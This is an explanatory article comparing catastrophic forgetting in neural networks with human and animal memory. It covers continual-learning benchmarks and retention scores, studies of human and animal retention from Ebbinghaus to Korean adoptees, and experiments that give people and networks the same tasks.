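# Continual learning and human memory: what benchmarks show about the gap in knowledge retention

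## Continual learning, forgetting, and how retention is scored

Continual learning means learning from a changing sequence of tasks or data while keeping earlier knowledge. People do this routinely. For example, an experienced pianist who takes up the violin can still play the piano. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current image recognition and language models, do it badly. When a network trains on one task and then another, its performance on the first usually drops sharply and quickly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

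New data keep arriving, and training a network on the new data alone makes it worse at what it could do before. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, companies usually deal with this by periodically retraining the entire network from scratch on all the data, even though this takes a lot of computation. Researchers have developed many methods that need less computation, often with human memory as the stated goal. The published scores don't clearly show whether any method reaches that goal, because the usual tests compare networks only with other networks.

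### Why training on a new task damages an old one

A neural network is a large mathematical function. An input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a simple nonlinear step. The weights store what the network has learned.

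Training changes a neural network's weights by gradient descent. Each step computes a measure of error, called the loss, on a batch of examples and works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower it. The step then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats thousands of times. Each step uses only the current batch, so if the data switch from task A to task B, the updates reduce B's loss regardless of their effect on A's. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) write that forgetting occurs because training for B changes weights that were important for A.

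Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let the output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at zero. Task A has a single example, with input (1, 1) and target output 2. Gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), which solves A exactly. Task B also has a single example, with input (1, 0) and target output 0. Since the second input is zero, training on B changes only $w_1$, which falls to 0. That solves B but lowers the output for A's example from 2 to 1. The weights (0, 2) solve both tasks, and gradient descent on the two examples together converges to them.

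Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, describe the same problem in networks with many weights. Training on the later task moves the weights to a point that is good for that task and bad for the earlier one, although another point has a small loss on both. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect such points in large networks because many different settings of the weights perform equally well, so some solution to B probably lies close to the solution already found for A. In practice, a network that forgets A when it trains on A and then B will learn both if the training mixes them, which shows that the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

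In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that neural networks might forget old tasks only mildly when learning a new one, because the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old tasks. Experiments that McCloskey and Cohen published in 1989 showed otherwise, and later work found the same weakness in modern deep networks.

Stopping the weights from moving would end the forgetting, and the learning too. The field speaks of stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to acquire new knowledge, and every remedy has to give up some of one for the other or pay in memory and computation. De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, sort the remedies into three families:

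- Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss that discourages changes to weights or outputs that mattered for earlier tasks.
- Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the training on new ones.
- Parameter isolation reserves separate weights or modules for different tasks.

Other surveys divide the field into more groups. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses five. But the older division is still in use, for instance in *SPARS* (2026), which adds only a class of hybrids.

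### Ten digits and three different tests

The most common toy problem in the field, Split MNIST, uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9). The network trains on one pair at a time, in order, without returning to earlier pairs. The experimenter then tests it on all ten digits.

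The result depends heavily on what the experimenter asks at that point. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings that researchers now use to organise much of the literature. Suppose the test image shows a 2.

In task-incremental learning, the network receives the image and the name of the task, here "the pair 2 and 3", so it only has to choose between those two digits. Networks for this setting usually have a separate set of output units for each pair, and the task name selects which set to read.

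In domain-incremental learning, the network does not receive the task's identity and does not need it, because the possible answers are the same in every task. When the digits are split into consecutive pairs, the network classifies each digit as even or odd. All five pairs share the same two output units, so training on 8 and 9 adjusts the units that gave the answer for 2 and 3.

In class-incremental learning, the network must identify which of the ten digits it is shown without being told which pair the digit belongs to. It must distinguish a 2 from a 3, which it was trained to do, but also a 2 from a 1, which it was not, because those two digits never appeared in the same stretch of training. A network can perfectly retain the ability to distinguish the digits within each pair and still have no basis for comparing digits across pairs.

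Let $X$ be the set of inputs, $C$ the set of tasks and $Y$ the set of answers within a task. In the task-incremental setting, the model is given the task along with the input and learns $X \times C \to Y$. In the domain-incremental setting, the answer does not depend on the task, so the model learns $X \to Y$. In the class-incremental setting, the task is part of the answer, so the model learns $X \to C \times Y$.

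Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias ran Split MNIST all three ways, using the same hidden layers each time and pairing the digits at random in each run. They trained one network on the five pairs in order, with nothing to prevent forgetting, and another on all ten digits at once (joint training). The accuracies below are in per cent.

| Setting | Question about an image of a 2 | Guessing | Plain sequential training | Joint training |
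|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Given the pair 2 and 3, which is it? | 50 | 84.3 | 99.7 |
| Domain-incremental | Even or odd? | 50 | 60.1 | 98.6 |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits? | 10 | 19.9 | 98.2 |

Joint training does almost equally well in every row, so the difficulty comes from the order of the data, not from the digits being harder to recognise in some settings. In the class-incremental setting, the plain network scores 19.9 per cent. A network that classified every image from the final pair correctly and every other image wrongly would score about 20 per cent, so the plain network behaves as if it had been trained on only those two digits.

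A claim that a method "hardly forgets" therefore means little unless the setting is known. When the task is identified at test time, training a separate network for each task eliminates forgetting, so van de Ven and colleagues argue that the real challenge in that setting is to make learning one task improve performance on others. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) describe the extreme case, where each task contains a single class and identifying the task gives away the answer.

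People meet all three settings. A musician can see which instrument is on the table. A driver copes with rain and snow without first classifying the weather. A child who learned cats and dogs last year and cows and horses this year can tell a cat from a cow. But much of life changes gradually and repeats, without the sharp boundaries between tasks that standard tests have. Researchers use the term "task-free continual learning" for tests that try to copy this.

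### The standard image sequences

Permuted MNIST creates each new task by applying one random rearrangement of pixel positions to every digit image, while the labels remain the ten digits. Kirkpatrick and colleagues liked this method because every task is as hard for their network as the original but needs a different solution. The difficulty stays the same because their network is fully connected and its structure does not encode which pixels are neighbours. People see a fully scrambled digit as speckle, so the tasks cannot fairly compare people with networks. Researchers usually treat Permuted MNIST as domain-incremental. It is used less now because many consider it too artificial, but it still serves as a controlled experiment. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), for example, scrambles only part of each image so that the similarity between successive tasks can vary by degrees.

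Split CIFAR-100 is closer to ordinary vision. CIFAR-100 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. The split version presents the classes in groups, but there is no standard grouping. Van de Ven and colleagues used ten tasks of ten classes. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used twenty tasks of five. Zenke and colleagues started with the ten classes of a related dataset, CIFAR-10, then added five groups of ten from CIFAR-100. *Benchmarking Continual Learning from Cognitive Perspectives* (2023) lists versions with two to fifty tasks.

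The amount of practice varies even more. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato showed each training image once, reasoning that people seldom see the same example twice. In their 2022 comparison, van de Ven and colleagues trained on each ten-class task for 5,000 steps of 256 images, showing every image about 256 times. Two results on "Split CIFAR-100" can therefore come from quite different experiments, and anyone comparing them with human results would have to decide how much practice counts as equal. The older sequences are also still in use. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) tests its method against regularisation, replay and expanding networks on streams of MNIST digits.

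### The accuracy matrix and the three usual scores

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also supplied the bookkeeping. After each task the experimenter tests the network on every task and writes the results in a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Reading down a column shows what became of one task as training moved on. Here is a made-up run with three tasks, in per cent:

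| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 95 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 70 | 94 | |
| After training on task 3 | 50 | 80 | 93 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row. For $T$ tasks,

$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}$$

which here gives (50 + 80 + 93) / 3 = 74.3.

The forgetting score, which comes from Chaudhry and colleagues, takes the best accuracy each earlier task ever had, subtracts its accuracy at the end, and averages the differences:

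$$\text{forgetting score} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{j \le i \le T-1} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}\right)$$

Task 1 fell from 95 to 50 and task 2 from 94 to 80, so the score is (45 + 14) / 2 = 29.5. The sum excludes the last task because no task came after it to disturb it.

Backward transfer compares the final accuracy with the accuracy straight after the task's own training:

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

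The result is (−45 − 14) / 2 = −29.5. Negative values mean forgetting. A positive value, which is rare, would mean that later learning had improved performance on earlier tasks.

In this run, backward transfer is the forgetting score with its sign reversed, because accuracy on both earlier tasks was highest right after their own training. The two measures can differ when accuracy on a task rises during later training. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a task whose accuracy goes from 70 to 80, then to 60 and 50, as three more tasks follow. The forgetting score is 30 points because it is measured from the peak of 80. Backward transfer is −20 because it compares the final accuracy with the initial 70, leaving out the temporary improvement.

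These scores come from work on small image classifiers, and researchers now apply them to language models with little change. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) calls the pairing of average error and average forgetting "standard practice in continual learning". *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) reports all three scores for a model trained on three text tasks, one after another.

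Each score is easy to misread on its own. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues describe two hypothetical networks with the same average accuracy. One scores 0 on an old task and 100 on a new one because it has forgotten the old task, while the other scores 100 on the old task and 0 on the new one because it never learned the new task. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, makes the same criticism of averages.

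The forgetting score has the opposite weakness, since a network that learns little can score well because it has little to forget. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own experiments, each of twenty tasks used digits rotated by a different angle, with 1,000 training images per task and one pass through the data. A single network with no protection against forgetting finished with an average accuracy of 53 per cent and a backward transfer of −8 points. Twenty small separate networks, one per task, forgot nothing and so had a backward transfer of zero, but they had learned little and averaged only 56 per cent accuracy. A single network trained on the same images in shuffled order reached 83 per cent.

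More practice can make a network look more forgetful. When the unprotected network made five passes through each task instead of one, its backward transfer went from −8 to −40. Its average accuracy also fell, from 53 to 43, so it did end up worse. But judging from the published figures, its accuracy on a task just after training on it had risen from about 61 to about 81 per cent, and a good part of the larger loss is due to that higher starting point. For this reason, *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* reports the accuracy just after training beside the final scores. Chaudhry and colleagues add a measure called intransigence, which is the accuracy joint training reaches on the newest task minus the accuracy the continual learner reaches on it.

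The forgetting score also does not account for guessing. In the worked example, accuracy on task 1 ends at 50 per cent. If each task is a pair of digits and the network is told which pair to choose from, guessing would also give 50 per cent, so the network has retained nothing of task 1. If it is choosing among all ten digits, guessing would give only 10 per cent, so it has retained a good deal. The forgetting score is 29.5 in both cases. Such a score and a human one would both need correcting for chance before they could be compared.

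### What a method's score is compared with

An accuracy of 74.3 can only be judged against a reference level. Papers normally report two, both from networks of the same design. The floor is the accuracy after training on the tasks one after another with no countermeasure, which shows how much forgetting there was to prevent. The target is the accuracy after joint training on all the tasks. In the 2022 comparison, the jointly trained network got the same total number of training steps as the sequential one, but every batch drew on all the tasks, so training on each task continued throughout.

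Joint training is a fitting comparison because Wang and colleagues describe the field's typical goal as learning contents one by one and behaving "as if they were observed simultaneously". Work outside digit recognition uses the same comparison. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (2026), which studies robots that judge which ground they can cross, takes retraining on all past data as its "upper-bound baseline". *Continual Object Detection* (2022) describes a score that divides a method's final accuracy on each task by the accuracy of joint training. If joint training reached 95 on all three tasks of the worked example, the ratios would be 0.53, 0.84 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.78.

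Calling the score of a network trained on shuffled data an "upper bound" is a slight overstatement, because a continual learner can exceed it through helpful transfer between tasks or just better use of limited training. In the rotated-digit experiment, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, which stores some old examples, reached 86 per cent after one pass, three points above the network trained on shuffled data.

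Neither level is a human score, because no people took the test, and this is the larger difficulty for any comparison with people. On Split CIFAR-100 in the class-incremental setting, van de Ven and colleagues measured 7.7 per cent for plain sequential training and 49.8 per cent for joint training. A method that reached 49.8 per cent would close the whole gap as the benchmark defines it but still misclassify about half of the test images. That ceiling also depends on the network, and would be different for a network other than the one used here, which had five image-processing layers that the experimenters had trained on CIFAR-10 and then held fixed.

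Comparison with joint training can also understate how well a network retains knowledge relative to a person. Joint training rehearses every task until the last step, so it involves no forgetting, while a person who learned ten groups of pictures one after another would presumably forget some of the early ones. A network could therefore fall well short of joint training and still retain as much as that person does. Papers in the field also differ in how they describe human retention. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias write that people and other animals learn new skills "without compromising those that were already learned". De Lange and colleagues say that people may gradually forget old information but rarely lose it completely. Both papers use these remarks to motivate experiments on networks, and neither measured human memory. The scores in this literature measure how far a network falls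 short of joint training, so a comparison with people would need a separate measurement.

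## How much people and animals retain, and what would count as matching them

Psychologists have measured forgetting since about 1880, when Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory. How much people retain depends on the material, the amount of practice and the kind of test, so there is no single human score for a network to match. People lose most of a list of meaningless syllables within a day, but they keep much of their school Spanish for decades and can recognise thousands of pictures after seeing each one once.

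### Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve and the savings measure

Ebbinghaus wanted material without meaning, so that no list would be easier than another. He invented nonsense syllables, arranged them in rows of 13, and read each row aloud until he could recite it correctly twice in succession. After a delay of between 20 minutes and 31 days he learned the same rows again. His measure of memory was savings, the share of the original effort that he no longer needed:

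$$Q(t) = \frac{L - L_t}{L}$$

If learning a list takes an effort of $L$, counted in seconds or repetitions, and relearning it after a delay $t$ takes $L_t$, savings are $(L - L_t)/L$. For a list that took 25 repetitions at first and 20 a day later, savings are 5/25, or 20 per cent. Savings of zero mean that the earlier learning no longer helps, and savings of 100 per cent mean that the learner still knows the whole list.

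In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment with Dros, aged 22, as the only subject. He practised on 33 lists and then learned and relearned 69 more, each with eight rows of 13 syllables, at a speaking rate of 150 beats a minute. This took about 70 hours over 75 days. The table gives percentage savings for Ebbinghaus, for Dros, and for Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication.

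| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2 | 54.4 | 44.2 | 47.2 |
| 1 hour | 44.2 | 43.2 | 32.5 | 37.3 |
| 9 hours | 35.8 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| 1 day | 33.7 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 31.7 |
| 2 days | 27.8 | 36.5 | 28.6 | 23.0 |
| 6 days | 25.4 | 30.9 | 20.5 | 16.8 |
| 31 days | 21.1 | 25.8 | 20.1 | 4.1 |

All four people forgot quickly at first and then more slowly. Ebbinghaus lost 42 points in the first 20 minutes but only 13 between the first day and the thirty-first. In 1885 he summarised his results in a formula, with $t$ in minutes and the logarithm to base 10:

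$$Q(t) = \frac{1.84}{(\log t)^{1.25} + 1.84}$$

Ebbinghaus's equation predicts 21 per cent retention at 31 days, which matches his measurement. It fits his own data better than those of Mack and Dros, so the general shape of the forgetting curve is better established than the exact equation.

Dros's last value is much lower than the others. His column counts repetitions, but his savings at 31 days were also low when measured by time, at 9 per cent. Murre and Dros considered several explanations. He may forget more over long periods. He also learned all the 31-day lists near the start, when he was learning faster, and between 23 and 33 other lists came between learning and relearning. They could not separate the effect of those lists from the effect of time, because longer intervals also contained more lists.

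The time Dros needed to learn a new list also rose by 2.67 seconds a day, or about 200 seconds over the whole experiment, on lists that took him around half an hour each. Murre and Dros suggest the cause was fatigue or proactive interference, in which older learning gets in the way of new learning. People, too, can lose some plasticity when they learn a lot of similar material.

For comparisons with networks, savings has one advantage over the forgetting score, which tends to be larger for a network that learned a task better to begin with. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, proved that savings does not depend on the starting level if learning is linear. Suppose that each second of study adds a fixed amount $\nu$ to the strength of a memory, and that after a delay $t$ a fraction $f(t)$ of the strength remains. Recitation requires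 a strength of $\nu L$. After the delay, $\nu L f(t)$ is left, and relearning has to supply the rest:

$$\nu L_t = \nu L - \nu L f(t)$$

Dividing by $\nu L$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{L - L_t}{L} = f(t)$$

The learning rate and the required strength cancel out, so savings equals the surviving fraction of the memory.

Linear learning is a strong assumption, but it fits Ebbinghaus's own data well. In another experiment, he read lists between 0 and 64 times on one day and learned them fully the next. The time he needed on the second day fell almost in a straight line, from 1,270 seconds with no earlier readings to 454 seconds after 64, so each reading saved about 13 seconds. Networks often improve fast at first and then level off, so their savings would depend partly on where the experimenter sets the pass mark.

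Psychologists largely stopped using savings as a measure during the twentieth century. Learners need long practice before their times become stable. Scores are unreliable when learners have to get everything right, though a lower pass mark, such as 50 or 80 per cent correct, helps. Savings also can't measure the forgetting of material so easy that people learn it in one attempt.

### School Spanish after fifty years

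Nonsense syllables are close to a worst case for retention. In *Semantic memory content in permastore*, Bahrick (1984) studied how well people remembered Spanish, which they had spent years learning. He tested the reading comprehension, vocabulary and grammar of 733 people who had taken Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. He also asked how much Spanish they had studied, what grades they got, and how often they had read, written, spoken or heard it since.

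Bahrick studied how much Spanish people retained after taking courses in it. Their knowledge declined for the first three to six years, stayed level for up to 30 years, and then declined again. Much of what they had learned was still accessible after 50 years. Most of them had used Spanish so little that Bahrick found no significant effect of rehearsal, but their level of original training and their grades predicted how much they retained. Bahrick called the lasting part "permastore" and argued that individual pieces of knowledge either disappear within about six years or last more than 25.

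Bahrick compared different people at different delays and estimated what each had once known from their courses and grades, so his curve is less direct evidence than a record of the same people over time would be. The final decline may also be due largely to ageing rather than to the delay. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope make this point about a similar study of names and faces, in which the marked drop after 47 years came when the participants were in their late sixties.

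### Thousands of pictures

Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, showed 14 adults pictures of 2,500 objects over five and a half hours, for three seconds each. Ten minutes after the last picture, the participants saw 300 pairs of pictures and had to choose the one they had seen before in each pair. They were right 92.5 per cent of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, 87.6 per cent when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87.2 per cent when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. Guessing would give 50 per cent. If participants were always right when they remembered a picture and guessed when they didn't, they remembered about 85, 75 and 74 per cent of the pictures well enough to tell them from the alternatives.

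A second task in the same experiment is closer to a continual-learning test. As they watched, participants pressed a key whenever a picture reappeared. They caught nearly all repeats with up to 63 other pictures in between, and about 80 per cent with 1,023 in between, roughly two hours after the first showing. They wrongly reported a repeat on 1.3 per cent of the other pictures. The rate of missed repeats followed a power law in the number of intervening pictures, so participants forgot gradually as new pictures arrived.

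Brady and colleagues chose objects from different categories to limit confusion between them. Konkle, Brady and colleagues, in *Conceptual Distinctiveness Supports Detailed Visual Long-Term Memory for Real-World Objects*, made the task harder by showing several objects of the same kind among 2,800 pictures. Accuracy was still 82 per cent with 16 examples in a category. The two-choice test somewhat overstates how much people remember. According to the review *Keeping it real*, other kinds of test have given lower estimates of how many pictures people retain.

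These participants had to remember the pictures for hours, but animals have taken part in much longer experiments. In *Capacity and limits of associative memory in pigeons*, Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) trained two pigeons for 700 daily sessions over about three years. A bird saw a picture, pecked at it, and then went to a food hopper on the left or right. The experimenters assigned the correct side for each picture at random, so the bird had to memorise every picture separately. In most sessions, half of the 120 trials showed a new set of 30 pictures, twice each, and the other half showed pictures drawn at random from all the sets the bird had already mastered. When the bird reached 85 per cent correct on the new set in two successive sessions, that set joined the old ones and another replaced it.

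By the end, one of the pigeons, Linus, chose correctly on 73 per cent of trials with 1,825 old pictures. Corrected for guessing, this means Linus remembered about 46 per cent of the pictures, or some 840. Cook and colleagues estimated that Linus held 822 pictures in memory over the last months and the other bird 845, and both numbers had stopped growing. The pigeons still learned new sets as fast as before, so their stability suffered but their plasticity did not. The other bird needed 7.2 sessions per set at the start and 7.4 at the end, while Linus went from 9.4 to 7.4.

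In rough benchmark terms, each set of pictures in this experiment is a task. A bird's accuracy was at least 85 per cent when it finished a set, and after 68 sets Linus averaged 73 per cent on old pictures, a drop of about 12 points. After correction for guessing, the drop is much larger, from 70 to 46 per cent, so Linus had lost about a third of what he had learned.

The pigeons spent half of each session rehearsing old pictures, with food for correct answers, so the proper comparison is with a network that uses replay rather than one without countermeasures. Each picture was rehearsed less often as the collection grew. With 1,825 old pictures and 60 rehearsal trials a session, each one came up about once in 30 sessions. The birds' accuracy was still in the mid-70s, in percent, on pictures they had not seen for more than 60 sessions, or about three months. They did best on the sets they had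 learned first, probably because those had come up most often. The unprotected network in the split-digit test, by contrast, performed as if it had been trained only on its last pair.

Fagot and Cook (2006), in *Evidence for large long-term memory capacities in baboons and pigeons*, used equivalent procedures to test how many pictures each species could memorise. The pigeons reached their limit at 800 to 1,200 pictures. The baboons had memorised at least 3,500 to 5,000 after more than three years and had not reached a limit. No comparable human figure exists because, as Cook explained in Tufts Journal's *Smart birds*, such a study would take too long to run with people.

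Animals do much worse when they see something only once. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* describes hundreds of experiments in which an animal sees one stimulus for a few seconds and, after a delay, has to choose it from a pair. Birds and non-human mammals learn to do this almost perfectly without a delay, but their performance drops quickly with even a short one, while people can do it without errors after 48 hours. The large numbers for pigeons and baboons therefore apply to pictures they saw many times and got food for. Repeated practice can also help animals remember outside the laboratory. *Pigeons retain partial memories of homing paths years after learning them* reports that homing pigeons still remembered part of a route after several years, though apparently not all of its landmarks.

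### First languages that seem to vanish

People can also completely lose a first language, at least by ordinary measures. Pallier and colleagues (2003), in *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults*, tested adults born in Korea whom French families had adopted in childhood. They spoke fluent French, reported no conscious memory of Korean, and did no better on tests of Korean than French people who had never been exposed to the language.

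Later experiments gave adoptees a chance to relearn. In *Early development of abstract language knowledge*, Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017) studied 29 Dutch adults who had been adopted from Korea between the ages of three months and almost six years, and 29 matched Dutch controls. Both groups practised identifying the three Korean versions of the "t" sound, which Dutch speakers find hard to tell apart, in 13 sessions over 10 to 12 days.

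Before the training, the adoptees and the controls did equally badly. The adoptees improved more during the training, and the difference was largest in the first half. They also improved more at pronouncing the sounds, although they had not practised pronunciation. About half of the adoptees had left Korea before they were six months old, too young to have spoken any Korean, and they benefited as much as those who had left after the age of 17 months. The adoptees had retained some knowledge of the sounds, but they showed no sign of having retained vocabulary, since they were no better than the controls at recognising Korean childhood words.

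Contact with Korean after adoption probably does not explain the result. Sixteen of the adoptees had made short visits to Korea, but so had 15 of the controls. Choi and colleagues also describe a study of children adopted from India into American families. Before training, these children heard an Indian sound contrast no better than other children did, but after one short session they heard it better. Another study found no advantage for adoptees who had already studied Korean for about two years. The benefit may exist mainly at the start of relearning, in which case a test given too late would miss it.

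The little direct evidence available suggests that the second language did not displace the first. *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* compared brain responses to the tones of the birth language with responses to the vowels of the adoptive one. People with stronger responses to one tended to have stronger responses to the other as well, whereas competition between the languages should have produced the opposite pattern.

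### Why these figures do not transfer directly to networks

Most human studies measure loss over time, while machine benchmarks measure loss after other training. A trained network stored on a disk for 31 days keeps the same weights and forgets nothing. The time axis of Ebbinghaus's curve therefore has no direct counterpart for a network, and the number of later tasks or training steps has to replace it. In people, the effects of time and later learning are hard to separate because everyone keeps learning as time passes. When new learning impairs memory of older learning, psychologists call it retroactive interference. Experiments with word pairs and rule learning isolate this effect better than any of the studies above.

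Between learning and testing, people also think about the material, come across it again, and sleep, and experimenters cannot fully control this. In the table above, Mack and Dros had higher savings after one day than after nine hours, and Murre and Dros conclude that the curve probably jumps upwards at 24 hours, which some researchers attribute to sleep. During sleep, the brain replays some recent activity. A network that trains on one task and moves straight to the next gets none of this unless its designers add it.

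The tests differ too. Recognising a picture is easier than recalling it, and both Bahrick's results and the studies of names and faces depend on whether the experimenter tests recognition or recall. Brady's participants and Cook's pigeons were tested with pictures they had studied, so those experiments measure memory for examples. Image benchmarks measure whether a network keeps a skill, because it has to classify images that were not in its training data.

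Adults also come to an experiment with a lifetime of knowledge. Brady's participants already knew what the objects were and only had to remember which ones they had seen. Many benchmark networks start from random weights and have to learn visual features while learning the task. This probably makes them look worse compared with people than they would after broad pretraining.

### Criteria for human-like retention

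The memory studies still suggest criteria for a fair comparison. The table lists six of them and how fully the usual scores (average accuracy, the forgetting score and backward transfer) capture each one.

| Criterion | What to measure | Captured by standard scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | The share of the original knowledge that is gone, after correction for guessing | Partly: the scores give raw percentage points |
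| Course of the loss | Whether forgetting slows down and levels off above zero | No, although the accuracy matrix contains the data |
| Savings | How much faster the learner relearns old material than a beginner learns it | No |
| No stored raw data or task labels | Retention without an archive of old examples and without being told the task | Partly: the test setting controls the labels, but the scores ignore stored data |
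| Transfer | Whether the learner keeps old knowledge and also uses it to learn new tasks better | Partly: backward transfer covers only the effect on old tasks |
| Scale | The number of tasks and the length of the learning history | No: the benchmark fixes both |

A network can lose a lot early and still resemble a person, since Ebbinghaus's savings had dropped to 58 per cent after 20 minutes. The human curves stand out because they later flatten, at around 20 per cent for three of the four people who learned syllables and much higher for school Spanish. To see whether a network's curve also flattens, an experimenter has to follow its performance on one task as it learns many later ones, because an average over all tasks hides the shape of the curve.

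The adoptee studies are the best argument for including savings. If researchers had only tested the adoptees' Korean, they would have concluded that nothing was left. No one knows how long the adoptees took to learn the sounds as infants, so Choi and colleagues could not use Ebbinghaus's formula. Instead, they compared the adoptees with people who had never learned Korean. Networks also sometimes retain knowledge that does not show in their answers, and the same design works for them. Researchers can retrain one network on a task it seems to have forgotten, train another that never saw the task, and compare how fast they improve.

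The fourth criterion is the most debatable. People don't keep an exact record of everything they have seen, and a method that keeps one avoids part of the problem. But people remember particular examples in some detail, as Brady's participants did, and Brady and colleagues warn that their data do not show what form those memories take. Banning stored examples completely could therefore hold networks to a stricter standard than people. It seems fairer to report how much a method stores and how its retention changes as that amount shrinks.

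These studies provide little evidence on transfer, mostly because psychologists used materials such as nonsense syllables and randomly assigned pictures, which share no structure that could help with the next list or set. The closest evidence is Choi and colleagues' finding that training in hearing also improved pronunciation. Transfer still matters as a criterion, because a learner that kept each task entirely separate could retain everything and still start every new task as a beginner.

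The benchmarks test retention on a much smaller scale than the studies of people and animals. Split CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in at most about 50 tasks, while Linus the pigeon learned 68 sets and Bahrick's participants kept some of their Spanish through fifty years of other learning. A network could be tested in less time, but it would need a comparable amount of later training, and it is hard to say how much a person learns in fifty years.

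## Experiments that give people and networks the same tasks

A few experiments give people and networks the same tasks in the same order, which makes their forgetting easier to compare. In some of these experiments, people also overwrite what they learned earlier, and some networks retain it without any added method to prevent forgetting.

### Word pairs and sums

In 1959, Barnes and Underwood measured retroactive interference. People first learned an A–B list, which paired nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, for example). They then learned an A–C list, which paired the same syllables with new adjectives. As they practised the new list, they gradually forgot the old one.

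McCloskey and Cohen gave a neural network a version of this task in 1989. The network's input combined a pattern for the syllable with a pattern for the list, which gave it enough information to pick the right adjective. When training mixed the two lists, the network learned both. When A–C followed A–B, the network retained almost none of the A–B pairs after an amount of A–C practice that left people with about half. Its answers for those pairs tended to resemble the A–C adjectives.

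McCloskey and Cohen also trained a network on simple addition, as *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes. The network learned the 17 sums that add 1 to a single digit, and then the 17 that add 2. Within five rounds of practice on the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100 to 20 per cent. It was 1 per cent after ten rounds and zero after 15. Accuracy fell at first even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets. McCloskey and Cohen tried adding hidden units (the units between input and output), changing the learning rate, giving extra practice on the old sums and freezing some of the weights, but none of this solved the problem.

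In these early experiments, an answer counted as wrong if even one output unit was too far from its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured savings instead, and found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn the old material very quickly. According to French, later work showed that some catastrophic forgetting is more severe than this.

Part of the difference may come from people's prior knowledge. McRae and Hetherington trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain before teaching it new items, and catastrophic interference disappeared. New items from such a domain resemble what the network has already learned, so they require only small changes to its weights. Prior knowledge probably helps less with A–B and A–C pairs, because people have no reason to expect *dax* to be paired with *regal*.

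Gradual forgetting may not be universal among animals. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They took as long to relearn the 40-second interval as they had taken to learn the 8-second one, so they showed no savings (faster relearning of something learned before). Rats that had first learned both intervals mixed together could later switch between them quickly. French thinks the 8-second training may have completely wiped out the earlier learning, as it would in a simple network. The evidence is indirect, though, because the rats also had to unlearn the 8-second interval before they could return to the old one.

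### Planting trees in two gardens

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues studied how training order affects people and networks in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (2018). Participants saw computer-generated trees, each shown with a north or a south garden, and decided whether to plant the tree there. The trees varied in leafiness and branchiness. Only leafiness mattered in one garden and only branchiness in the other, and participants had to discover this from the points they won or lost.

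About 200 people each did 400 training trials, 200 in each of two gardens. One group finished all its trials in one garden before moving to the other. The other groups changed gardens every 20 trials, every two trials or at random. Everyone then took the same test of 200 trials, with new trees, no feedback and the gardens in random order. A picture of the garden appeared before each tree, so participants always knew which task they were doing, as in task-incremental learning.

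The people who had trained in blocks of 200 did best, beating the random-order group by about half a standard deviation and the group that switched every two trials by 0.8. They were also better on trials where the garden had just changed, although they had seen only one such change in training. People trained in random order were more likely to use a single compromise rule in both gardens, mixing leafiness with branchiness, while those trained in blocks kept the two rules more separate. This may explain why blocked training worked better.

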